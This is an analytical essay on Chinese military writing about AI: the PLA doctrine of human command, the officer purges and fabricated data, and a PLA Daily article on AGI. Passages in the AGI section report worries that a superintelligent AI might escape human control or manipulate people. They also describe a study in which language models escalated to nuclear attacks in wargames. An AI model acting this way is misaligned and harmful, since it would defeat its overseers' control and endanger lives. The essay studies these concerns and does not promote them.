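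The remaining argument is that machines lack human ingenuity, creativity and flexibility. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite seven articles for it, more than for the other two arguments together. In one, published in the party journal Qiushi in October 2019, Li Xu wrote that intelligent machines could not imitate the PLA's history of beating stronger enemies through flexible strategy. Ma adds heroism, daring and "indestructible political beliefs" to the qualities that machines lack.

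AlphaGo had already weakened this argument in 2016, when it won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a move that expert commentators took for a mistake. A machine could evidently surprise experts, at least in a game with fixed rules. Li Xu makes a stronger argument when he says that every weapon has an Achilles heel and that people are good at finding it. An enemy who builds decoys or jams a data link changes the rules, and a machine trained only under the old ones may cope badly.

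### What human control covers

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found human-machine teaming in 34 of the 52 articles, or 65 per cent. "Teaming" covers very different arrangements, so this doesn't mean that two-thirds of the writers wanted people to make the decisions in battle.

Li Xu wants commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders themselves, and he calls total autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Fu Wanjuan, Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei would have people set the goals and supply the software and data before the AI carries out the mission, which means the last human decision might come weeks before the first shot.

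Pollpeter and Kerrigan also describe a stricter position, in which people control autonomous weapons at every step of the OODA loop. Their footnote cites an essay on Chinese emigrants by the historian Wang Gungwu, which is plainly a mistake, so readers can't find out which PLA writer held that view.

A minority of writers expected machines to take over. Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen thought that more advanced AI would coordinate operations, set the pace of battle and make the decisions. Li Minghai expected people and machines to swap roles, so that people would support decisions made by machines. Lieutenant General He Lei wrote that autonomous systems would replace people wherever they could.

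The majority and the minority partly overlap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's notes cite the same article by Chai Shan for the majority view that people will always be decisive and for the minority view that AI command systems will replace them. The notes also cite articles by Li Minghai, He Lei and Dong Jianmin for both sides. Chen and Cong's article is the only one they cite solely for the minority view.

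Writers can hold both views if they think people will choose whether to fight and for what, while machines work out how to fight. They may also mean that people are in charge now and machines will be later. Or they may add a sentence about people because an article in a party newspaper would look wrong without one.

### Counting the commander's authority

PLA writers have kept the doctrine as their interest in AI has grown. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, used Chinese keywords to find about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control. He then looked for combinations of words and nearby phrases that placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with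 a human commander. The table shows shares calculated from his counts.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The share rose from about one article in 21 to one in 16. Both figures look low partly because many articles that mention AI deal with subjects such as maintenance or training, where nobody would expect a sentence on the commander's authority. It is fairer to compare the second row with the articles that link AI to command. Lim says these roughly tripled, nearly matching the 3.4-fold growth in articles asserting the commander's authority. So PLA Daily repeats the reassurance more often mainly because it writes about AI and command more often. It does not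 seem to insist on the point much more strongly than it did in 2018.

Keyword counts also cannot separate an argument from a ritual sentence, or a writer's own view from his description of American policy. Lim's search phrases include "human-in-the-loop", which appears in the February 2020 PLA Daily article on "data in the loop", though its author expected the human role to shrink. Lim's rules may have excluded such articles, but a search this large probably let some through. He treats his numbers as a record of how often the newspaper frames the issue in a certain way, which he considers evidence of "institutional commitment", not sincerity.

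Lim also found that writers defended human command in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. They typically say that only a person can bear responsibility for the risks of war. He warns against reading too much into the ratio because operational language can serve political purposes. The ratio also partly reflects vocabulary, since almost any article about fighting will mention commanders and the battlefield.

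### The purge and the machines

Lim connects these articles to the purge of the PLA's senior officers. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim calls them the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. In September the Politburo expelled both from the party and the military, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Zhang Shengmin, the general who remained on the commission with Xi, had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

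Lim argues that the purges show Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that the investment in AI shows his hope that machines can make up for them. He takes the point about AI from three American researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul. The Decoder reports their warning that the PLA may be tempted to substitute AI decision systems for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. Lim doubts that this would work, and PLA Daily's writers have rejected the idea for years. He also thinks the purges will spoil the data that the machines need.

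There is good evidence that Xi distrusts professional officers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* finds it plausible that the fall of Zhang and Liu badly damaged his confidence in them and strengthened his preference for loyalty. The evidence that he sees AI as the remedy is much weaker. Xi called for military intelligentization in 2017, long before these purges. The three researchers' work rests on thousands of PLA requests for bids, which date from 2023 and 2024 according to CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), so those requests cannot be a response to the two men's fall. Many armed forces that have had no purge are also buying similar software.

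The PLA has long criticized some of its own officers for "five incapables", among them an inability to judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched their earlier sample for proposals to use AI to compensate for such failings and found none. This agrees with Lim's finding, but the two studies are not independent, since PLA Daily supplied most of the articles in their sample.

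Lim overstates the contradiction between the purge and the doctrine. He writes that PLA Daily has called *experienced* commanders indispensable, but his count covers articles that give the final decision to a human and not to a machine. An inexperienced general who has just been promoted meets that condition as well as Zhang Youxia did. The PLA is also filling some of the gaps. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts. (The broadcaster has no connection with the American CNA that published Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study.)

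His argument about data is stronger. Suppose a brigade has 100 vehicles, of which 60 work, and its frightened commander reports 90. A planning system that relies on the report will give the brigade a task that needs 90 vehicles. A human staff could make the same mistake, but an officer who knew the brigade might discount the figure. If the false reports also go into the system's training data, it will learn to overestimate what brigades in this condition can do. Lim notes that dishonest reports are much less of a problem for software that works mainly from sensors, such as a program that finds ships in satellite pictures.

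Lim found no PLA Daily article connecting the pressure on officers to lie with the data that military AI would use, though the newspaper discusses the two subjects separately. He found about 340 articles linking AI to the quality or management of data, and the annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

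Lim says open sources cannot settle whether PLA writers have missed the connection or cannot print it. The second explanation seems much more likely. The commission's disciplinary rules of late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so its leaders know that units lie, but an article on why they lie would have to criticize Xi's campaign in his own commission's newspaper.

### The dangers listed in 2023

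PLA Daily openly discusses the technical weaknesses of AI, as long as the cause is not political. Many of the 2023 articles that Takagi reviewed warned that unmanned weapons could escape human control, that biased training data could make a system malfunction, and that machines could start a war nobody intended. Some warned that a system with no moral sense would kill civilians indiscriminately, and argued for keeping a person in the loop to prevent it. Takagi does not say how many articles raised these dangers, so "many" could mean a large majority or a sizeable minority.

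Several articles discussed ChatGPT within little more than a year of its release. Their descriptions were fair for the chatbots of the time, but some are no longer accurate.

| Limit described in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model cannot take in new information after training | Largely gone, since models can search databases and the internet while they work |
| It does not recognize its own errors | Much weaker, since models check their reasoning, run code and correct the result, though they still make confident mistakes |
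| It answers at random on military matters outside its training data | Weaker where an armed force can give it the documents, unchanged where no records exist |
| Learning needs large amounts of labelled data | Weaker, since models learn a great deal from unlabelled data and can do much of the labelling |
| An enemy can corrupt the data or use decoys | Still serious |

One writer described ChatGPT as a program that only predicts the next word. That was accurate about how it produced text, but it was never a good guide to what such a program could do. Arguments for human command that rely on the failings of 2023's chatbots get weaker with each new model. The argument based on enemy deception has held up better because the enemy also improves.

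Takagi also found in these articles the conclusion that people would remain the decisive factor. One reason given was that AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a "technological singularity" arrived. This reasoning makes the doctrine depend on AI not surpassing human intelligence, a condition that Mao's version did not have.

The newspaper still expected AI to bring new forms of war. It argued that with enough data and a large enough network, quantitative change becomes qualitative change and new abilities emerge, and it cited ChatGPT as proof. The idea that quantity turns into quality is a standard Marxist principle, which Engels took from Hegel. A PLA theorist can therefore find Marxist support for trusting people and for trusting very large neural networks, but cannot choose between them on Marxist grounds alone.

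Another article compared the coming change to the arrival of the motor car. London's 300,000 horses had covered the streets in manure until cars replaced them. The writer suggested that many problems of conventional war might likewise become irrelevant. Even if that is right, it doesn't address the dangers on Takagi's list, which come from AI itself. Cars also brought lasting problems of their own, including crashes and exhaust fumes.

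Takagi concludes that the PLA is betting on AI despite being deeply aware of its limits. The articles support this conclusion about the newspaper's theorists. It is harder to tell whether the commission has made the same bet and is as aware of the limits, because the articles show only what it allows others to print.

### Obstacles named by specialists

Articles in technical journals are a better source on practical obstacles, because specialists write them for one another. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it.

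Of those 59 articles, people at PLA institutions wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Eight gave no affiliation, and the other three came from companies without clear defence links or from a government ministry. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state.

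The experts said the PLA needed better high-end sensors and better collection, management and analysis of military data. They worried that hackers could get into its networks and that communications could fail in an intense war. They thought its technical standards and testing were not rigorous enough. Many doubted that the systems would be trustworthy, and feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

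These obstacles limit how much a better algorithm can achieve. Suppose a strike on a ship needs a sensor to detect it, a link to carry the data, a program to identify the ship and another link to reach the missile. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole chain works 66 per cent of the time. Improving only the identification program to 99 per cent raises that to 72 per cent. Improving only the other three steps to 99 per cent raises it to 87 per cent, so a country with better AI could easily have a less reliable chain.

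Because authors might avoid criticizing the PLA openly, Bresnick treated a recommendation that China develop some technology as a sign that the PLA lacked it or needed to improve it. This is reasonable, but it may slightly overstate the PLA's weaknesses, since an engineer at a sensor company has his own reasons to recommend better sensors. Self-censorship would have the opposite effect. Bresnick also acknowledges that civilian authors may not know what the PLA already has.

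Fewer than half of the 130 articles in his sample discussed barriers, and many of the writers who did still expected AI to help China catch up with or surpass the United States, so the sample does not show that most Chinese experts are pessimistic. These complaints also did not depend on Maoist doctrine, since someone who thought machines would eventually do all the fighting would still want better sensors and secure networks. Almost all of the articles predate ChatGPT, which appeared in the last weeks of the period, but better language models would not by themselves fix problems such as jammed data links.

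### Jia and Wang on AI as an "enabler"

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, the civilian scholars who place AI within informatized war, make the most systematic Chinese case against treating AI as a revolution. In 2020 Jia taught at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University.

Jia and Wang begin with individual weapons. They estimate that training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, so a country that loses many pilots in a short war cannot replace them in time. Once an AI pilot is trained, engineers can copy it into every new aircraft. Jia and Wang also expect AI to make networks more resilient and speed up the OODA loop, so they call it an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized war.

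They deny that AI belongs in the same category as gunpowder, the machine or the computer. In their view, each of those created a new class of technology, whereas AI is one branch of information technology and depends on the sensors, networks and weapons of informatized war. They also complain that social scientists generalize from a few striking cases. They cite a 2016 newspaper article in which Yuan Yi inferred from AlphaGo's victory that computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration, and that command would change as a result.

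Part of their reasoning is out of date. They describe AI as a tool for tasks with clear boundaries and rules, such as playing Go or recognizing images, but large language models now handle many tasks that lack clear boundaries and rules. Jia and Wang allowed for this, ending their paper with a warning that AI might make a sudden leap. Their point about dependence on sensors and networks still holds, because a more general program still needs data on where the enemy is.

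Jia and Wang think swarms would make China and the United States more reluctant to start a war with each other. Each country can destroy the other's "key nodes" (关键节点), such as airfields, aircraft carriers and command centres. Swarms would make these attacks more effective, but they cannot replace the nodes, because big radars still need big antennas and a force that fights across an ocean still needs carriers and airfields. Both countries could therefore do more damage without becoming much safer.

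This argument fails to settle who would be able to retaliate. If each side has ten major bases and a surprise attack can destroy eight of the other's, the victim can strike back from only two. Both governments would then have reason to fear waiting, which is the danger Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei described in PLA Daily the same year. Jia and Wang suggest that scattered swarms might survive such an attack and strike back, but they present this as a long-term possibility.

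They have a stronger case on nuclear weapons, where the argument depends more on physics and geography than on the limits of software. Drones with ordinary explosives cannot destroy a hardened missile silo. They would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in tunnels deep inside a large country, and there would be too few underwater drones to find every missile submarine in the open ocean. AI cannot fill these gaps, because an algorithm cannot analyse a signal that no sensor has received. Once a missile has left the launch area, its warheads also travel too fast for drones to intercept.

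If enough nuclear weapons survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return, neither side gains by striking first. AI would then leave nuclear stability intact, and a country that led in AI could win battles without being able to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival. Jia and Wang name two risks to this stability. An underwater drone that hunts ordinary attack submarines could look like a threat to missile submarines, and a country losing conventional strength might rely more on its nuclear weapons.

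### Belief or duty

Chinese officers have strong political reasons to write that people decide wars. The claim comes from Mao, and the party commands the army through people. Political commissars work on the troops' loyalty and morale, which would matter less if machines did the fighting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that widespread AI could weaken the effect of political indoctrination, which the PLA has traditionally claimed as an advantage over its enemies. Officers who plan operations also have a personal interest in the claim that software cannot replace them.

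PLA Daily follows the party line closely when it writes about real commanders. In September 2026 its editorial said that expelling Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli would promote the military's "purity and honour", according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). The editors were very unlikely to print an article regretting the loss of the two men's experience, whatever the paper's theory pages had said about human judgement.

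But much of the argument does not depend on Mao's ideas. The American armed forces also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase quoted by The Decoder. The experts Bresnick cites are probably sincere in their worries about sensors, standards and testing, since they had no obvious political reason to complain and took some risk in doing so.

Chinese writers seem to repeat the general claim that people will always be decisive more out of duty than conviction. Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei all published detailed forecasts of machines taking over decisions in articles that also upheld the human role. If they had strongly believed the doctrine, it should have limited what they expected machines to do, and it hardly did. The narrower claim that a human must answer for the use of force probably reflects both duty and conviction. It suits the party, which can punish a general but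 not an algorithm, and it is also a sensible view that many officers in other countries share.

A commander might not use his final authority, even if the belief in it is sincere. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may find it safer to approve the computer's plan than to overrule it and be wrong. PLA Daily could still report that a human was in command, since the officer would have made the decision.

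## Artificial general intelligence in Chinese military writing

Much of the Chinese case for human commanders rests on tasks that AI did badly at the time of writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, would undercut that part of the case. It might also bear out the claim that PLA writers have supported least, that a lead in AI would be lasting.

"Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), a prominent PLA article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, deals directly with AGI. It appeared in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025, two months after an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

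### The authors

Rong and Hu both belong to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu is far better known. He is a professor and engineer who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of his military awards. By 2020 the PLA's online training platform had recorded more than 33 million plays of his lectures on the science of war.

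Hu's authorship matters because he has spent much of his career building software that simulates war and knows its flaws, which makes him hard to dismiss as an outsider who likes science fiction. But the article is only a signed essay on the theory pages, in a long-running column about intelligentized warfare. DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese model that startled American investors, only the day before the article appeared, so the article was not a reaction to it.

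### The article's questions

Rong and Hu first ask whether AGI is more than an aid to existing weapons. They write that many people think large language models only "enable" (赋能) what armed forces already have and cannot bring about a military revolution. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong called AI an "enabler" in much the same sense in 2020. Rong and Hu compare these models with cyberweapons, which many countries once expected to transform war but which now look somewhat overrated.

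They reply that AGI would be disruptive in an "entirely different" (完全不同) way. It would react faster and know more than any person, and it would speed up science and technology. It would also improve autonomous weapons and swarms so much that attack would become strong and defence difficult (攻强守难). They conclude that the PLA must prioritize AGI.

Part of this reply concerns existing AI rather than AGI. Rong and Hu point out that armed forces already use AI in weapons, intelligence analysis, decision-making, training and logistics, and say that "enabling" hardly covers all of this. But a tool can have many uses, and armies use electricity for all of those things too.

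Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would end war, starting from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 points from war, and no division of the territory can give both of them 60. If both know that the real odds are 70 to 30, the stronger expects 60 and the weaker 20, so any settlement that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 is better for both than war.

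Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many such mistakes. They doubt that it would prevent all wars, because some have other causes and because AGI is opaque and unfamiliar. They expect AGI to create an "artificial intelligence fog", a play on Clausewitz's fog of war. Leaders with excellent predictions might also become overconfident and gamble. And if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, a danger that PLA writers had already seen in narrower AI.

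Blainey's mechanism prevents war only if both governments agree on the odds of winning. If only the stronger country has AGI, the weaker one may still believe it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the war happens anyway. AGI would therefore do less for peace if one country had a lead in it than if both countries had it.

Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent, a threat too powerful for anyone to use, as with nuclear weapons. They think AGI would deter much less if people kept the authority to fire, but that giving AGI this authority would let machines with nothing at stake decide who lives and dies. The first claim is doubtful, since nuclear weapons have deterred for decades with people in charge of launching them. Rong and Hu argue more convincingly that governments will easily overestimate what an enemy's AGI can do, because nobody has practical experience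 of AGI in war. A country can test a bomb where others can detect it, but it has no similar way to show what its AGI would do in battle.

As evidence, Rong and Hu cite wargaming research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. They credit the research to Cornell University, but the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution. Cornell hosts the website where they posted the paper. Rong and Hu report the result correctly. All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. None of those models was close to AGI, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

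Rong and Hu raise the problem of control in the same part of the article. They cite the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. They add that some research teams think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligent AI, and they leave the matter for "deep reflection". PLA writers had often warned that drones might malfunction or escape their operators' control, but Rong and Hu worry that the system they describe might not obey even if it worked perfectly.

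Rong and Hu ask whether AGI would change the nature of war. They wonder whether machines fighting machines would still be violent and bloody war, and whether a simulation could settle the outcome before anyone fights. The simulation question is interesting because Hu is the PLA's leading designer of wargames, but he and Rong don't answer it. A government that lost a simulation would have good reason to dispute its assumptions, so it would accept the result only if it trusted the program more than its own generals.

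Rong and Hu also draw on the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that AI with command of language could reshape human culture. In his view, computers would not need killer robots, because they could persuade people to pull the trigger. Rong and Hu wonder whether people might come to worship AGI as a "deity". They take the cognitive domain further than most PLA writers do by suggesting that the machine itself, and not just the enemy's propagandists, might manipulate people.

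They take a conservative view of the nature of war, saying that its form may change but it will still compel an enemy to submit. They also say that AI must stay under human control and be aligned with human values. One of their reasons is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, which sounds more like an argument for limiting human control. Another is that AI learns from people and so will never be free of bias. Both are reasons why people should control AGI, but they don't address Hinton's point about whether people could.

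Lastly, Rong and Hu ask whether AGI could rewrite the theory of war. They grant that language models trained on the classics can offer views of their own, "not without originality". A New Year's Eve article in PLA Daily, printed three weeks earlier, was more critical. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), it described AI as working within predefined algorithmic limits and often giving unoriginal responses. Rong and Hu still insist that the science of war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI cannot grasp the practical side. They give no argument for this, and very few PLA officers have practical experience of war themselves.

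### The passages nearest to a decisive advantage

Three passages come close to claiming that AGI would decide the outcome of wars. The most important is a short remark that AGI would have its biggest effects by accelerating scientific and technological progress, because this could explain why a lead might last.

Suppose country A gets AGI a year before country B, and AGI makes military research five times faster. In that year, A does five years' worth of research and B does one. Once B gets AGI, it needs a little under ten months to reach the level A had at that point, and A is then still nearly ten months ahead. Although A's lead in weapons would be large, B would be only months behind, so the lead would be decisive only if A fought before B caught up or if the gap kept growing.

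The gap could grow if each generation of AI helped to build a better one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this cycle and think its early stages are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much of the work of AI engineering. They also cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Rong and Hu come close to describing such self-improvement when they say that AGI develops in short cycles and never stops evolving, but they don't say that it would build its own successors or that the first country to have it would stay ahead.

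The second passage makes a bolder claim about battle. Rong and Hu write that when unequal opponents meet, "the weaker side may have no opportunity to act at all". This is close to saying that better AI is enough to win. However, Rong and Hu say only that this "may" happen, and "unequal" could refer to weapons, numbers or anything else. The sentence also appears among questions about wars between machines.

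In the third passage, near the end, they call on readers to guard against an adversary's AGI surprise strike (突袭) and name this among the first tasks of the coming period. 突袭 is an ordinary military word for a sudden attack, so they probably mean an attack that uses AGI, not just the news that a rival has built it. They express a fear of defeat both here and in their advice to study AGI deeply "so as not to fall behind", without saying what the PLA would gain by getting AGI first.

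Other parts of the article are hard to reconcile with any claim of lasting dominance. Rong and Hu think AGI is easier to use than nuclear, biological or chemical technology and particularly likely to spread. They expect countries that are behind to field immature AGI weapons, and cheap equipment to set off an arms race. If so, the leader would soon face many rivals with similar technology. In a softer version of Mao's doctrine, they also hold that "human nature" (人性), by which they mean culture, history, behaviour and values, ultimately decides outcomes.

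The article supports the claim that a force may need AGI to avoid defeat. It also suggests, mostly in questions, that AGI might win battles. It doesn't claim that AGI would bring lasting dominance, although its remark about faster science would be a good starting point for that argument.

### Two meanings of 通用人工智能

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, in which 通用 means "general" or "all-purpose" and 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence". The term can therefore mean AI that equals people or AI that does many kinds of task. A program that drafts letters, reads X-rays and writes code is general-purpose AI even if it is worse than a professional at all three. Translating the term as "AGI" every time can make a plan for versatile software look like a plan for human-level AI.

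Rong and Hu avoid the problem by giving the Chinese term once and then using the English abbreviation AGI. Chinese company founders also use the abbreviation. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told an interviewer "我们目的地是AGI" ("Our destination is AGI"). Ye Chaoyang, who edits the column, uses the Chinese term in his afterword to Rong and Hu's article. He writes of a development from specialized AI to 通用人工智能, where either translation of the term works.

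The most disputed official use came in spring 2023, when a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", sets out both readings. The Believer says everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders must have discussed it. The Skeptic replies that the leaders probably had ChatGPT in mind, and that an article in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, soon explained the term by contrasting it with specialized AI (专用人工智能).

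Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, relies on the same People's Daily article, but the passage he quotes supports his argument less than he suggests. It does contrast specialized with general AI, but it also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能) and can generalize as people do. "Strong AI" normally means human-level AI. Yet the abilities the passage lists are modest. They are combining text, images and speech, and using past experience on new tasks, much of which commercial models can now do. The People's Daily article seems to conflate AI that is merely not specialized with human-level AI, and the Politburo may have done so too.

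### Whether the state pursues AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that AGI is a top-priority project for the party, and that Beijing pursues breakthroughs and wide adoption together, with each helping the other. A government can want both, so mentions of AI in factories and hospitals don't prove that the party doesn't want AGI.

The documents Johnson cites are weaker evidence. The first is the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a research subject. Chan notes that the plan mentions this only once, in passing. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech on AI, but says the speech "presupposed" AGI ambitions.

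At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called on China to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase has no word for "decisive"; 先机 means an early opening or the initiative. Later in the article, Johnson translates it as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which is closer. Chan points out that Xi didn't mention AGI on this occasion either.

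The translation problem is clearest in two documents from the summer of 2025. In June the industry ministry told its officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). Here 通用 plainly means "not tied to one industry", yet Johnson concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". In August the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, which Johnson takes as confirmation that the leadership treats AGI as a goal. None of the phrases he quotes from it contains 通用人工智能, the term for AGI. The policy's best-known targets are for adoption, 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and a country could meet them without any progress towards human-level AI.

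Johnson's best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with money and support from the city and the science ministry. Its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of human beings, which amounts to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) likewise reports that leading state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. Officials are evidently willing to fund AGI research, but funding an institute is a much smaller commitment than organizing national strategy around its success.

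Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had argued the opposite in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in June 2025. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the story of an American-Chinese race for dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways remains one. He writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. That September, he and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority.

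Ó hÉigeartaigh recognized the ambiguity of 通用人工智能. He also acknowledged that he did not know what was happening inside China's defence sector, where Rong and Hu work. Their article shows that people there were thinking about AGI in the full sense, but not that anyone had ordered them to build it.

In April 2026, Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He finds that Chinese officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology that improves many industries, as electricity did. Kong and Li (2026) read the party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan the same way in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*.

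He also finds little of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage nobody could overcome. The prevailing Chinese view seems to be that China could catch up quickly, though his examples come from technology, not the armed forces. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can rapidly copy it and sometimes do better. This view resembles the PLA's hope of "overtaking on the curve" and implies that an American lead would be temporary.

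Chan also looks for signs beyond official wording. He thinks a government racing to AGI would import every advanced chip it could, take central control of computing power and stop its companies from giving away their best models. In early 2026, he found China doing none of these things. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

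Ó hÉigeartaigh and Chan make the stronger argument about official texts, but their conclusion does not extend to everyone in China. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes several Chinese companies that want to build AGI. Zhang Peng, who runs one of them, wants a model to act in the world, learn from the results and modify itself.

### Whether the article stands alone

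PLA Daily writers had already mentioned a "technological singularity" in 2023, but mainly to reassure readers that people would remain decisive until it arrived. Rong and Hu made AGI their subject and asked what would happen after the singularity.

No comparable PLA article is known from the rest of 2025 or from 2026. The debate moved to more practical matters, such as how to use DeepSeek's models, what to buy and how to connect AI to command networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI, analysed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. Its subtitle describes integration as the key to the PLA's goals. Because the centre focuses on AGI, it would have had good reason to emphasise the subject if the journals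 had discussed it often.

New concepts from these years also do not depend on AGI. A September article in China Brief (2025) described "dissipative warfare", a PLA idea for pushing an enemy's whole system into disorder, as a potential new strategy for the AI era. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026, PLA Daily said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". The newspaper recommended integrating AI faster, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. Within a few years, the PLA could hope to copy the systems used in that war.

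The article therefore seems to be the only one of its kind in the PLA's published writing, but a search could easily miss others. An officer might call the same possibility "strong AI" or "superintelligence" (超级智能) instead of AGI, or might write for classified journals. Officers may also have reasons not to write about AGI. Staff officers who must make today's systems work have little use for a machine that may not exist for years. The subject is also politically awkward, because the party could not control an AI that no human could control. PLA Daily did publish that idea once, in January 2025, so its editors cannot have considered it forbidden at the time.

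## How Western and Japanese analysts read the texts

Kania testified about intelligentized warfare in February 2017 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on how economic ties with China affect American security. In November 2024 the same commission called for a "Manhattan Project" on AGI. By then, the Pentagon's annual reports on China and a national commission on AI had also mentioned the concept. Few of the American documents cite a PLA text directly, and several depend on a small number of English-language studies, so it matters what those studies claimed and which claims others repeated.

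### Kania's report and its caveats

Kania published *Battlefield Singularity* in November 2017 with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She argued that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war fundamentally, and that it was moving from looking for weak points in American forces to competing with them in innovation. She thought the United States was still ahead but "unlikely to sustain a decisive advantage in the long term".

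She also wrote that the PLA was seeking a "decisive edge" in the newest technologies. The same sentence gives the Chinese for "leapfrog development" (跨越发展) and "strategic front-line" technologies (战略前沿), but not for "decisive edge", which seems to be her own summary. The phrase refers to a lead in technology, which a country could have without winning a war.

Kania qualified her claims heavily. She wrote in a footnote to her introduction that referring to "the PLA" did not imply that its leaders agreed with one another. She found no official PLA strategy for AI and no settled theory of AI in war, and she described the PLA as still speculating and experimenting. She noticed "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in some of the writing. She could not judge from open sources how good the Chinese systems were. By "AI" she meant narrow AI, so her report is not evidence about AGI.

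Most of these caveats are in the footnotes or deep in the report, while the executive summary states plainly what "the PLA anticipates". Anyone who copies only the summary omits the caveats. The China Aerospace Studies Institute posted a passage from the summary on its website, including the statement that AI "will be critical to military power" in future war.

The summary attributes the battlefield singularity more carefully, to "certain PLA thinkers", but the endnote cites only one article, by Chen Hanghui. Kania named her report after the idea, though she did not expect the PLA to adopt full autonomy soon. Because of the title, more people probably heard about the idea than about her doubts.

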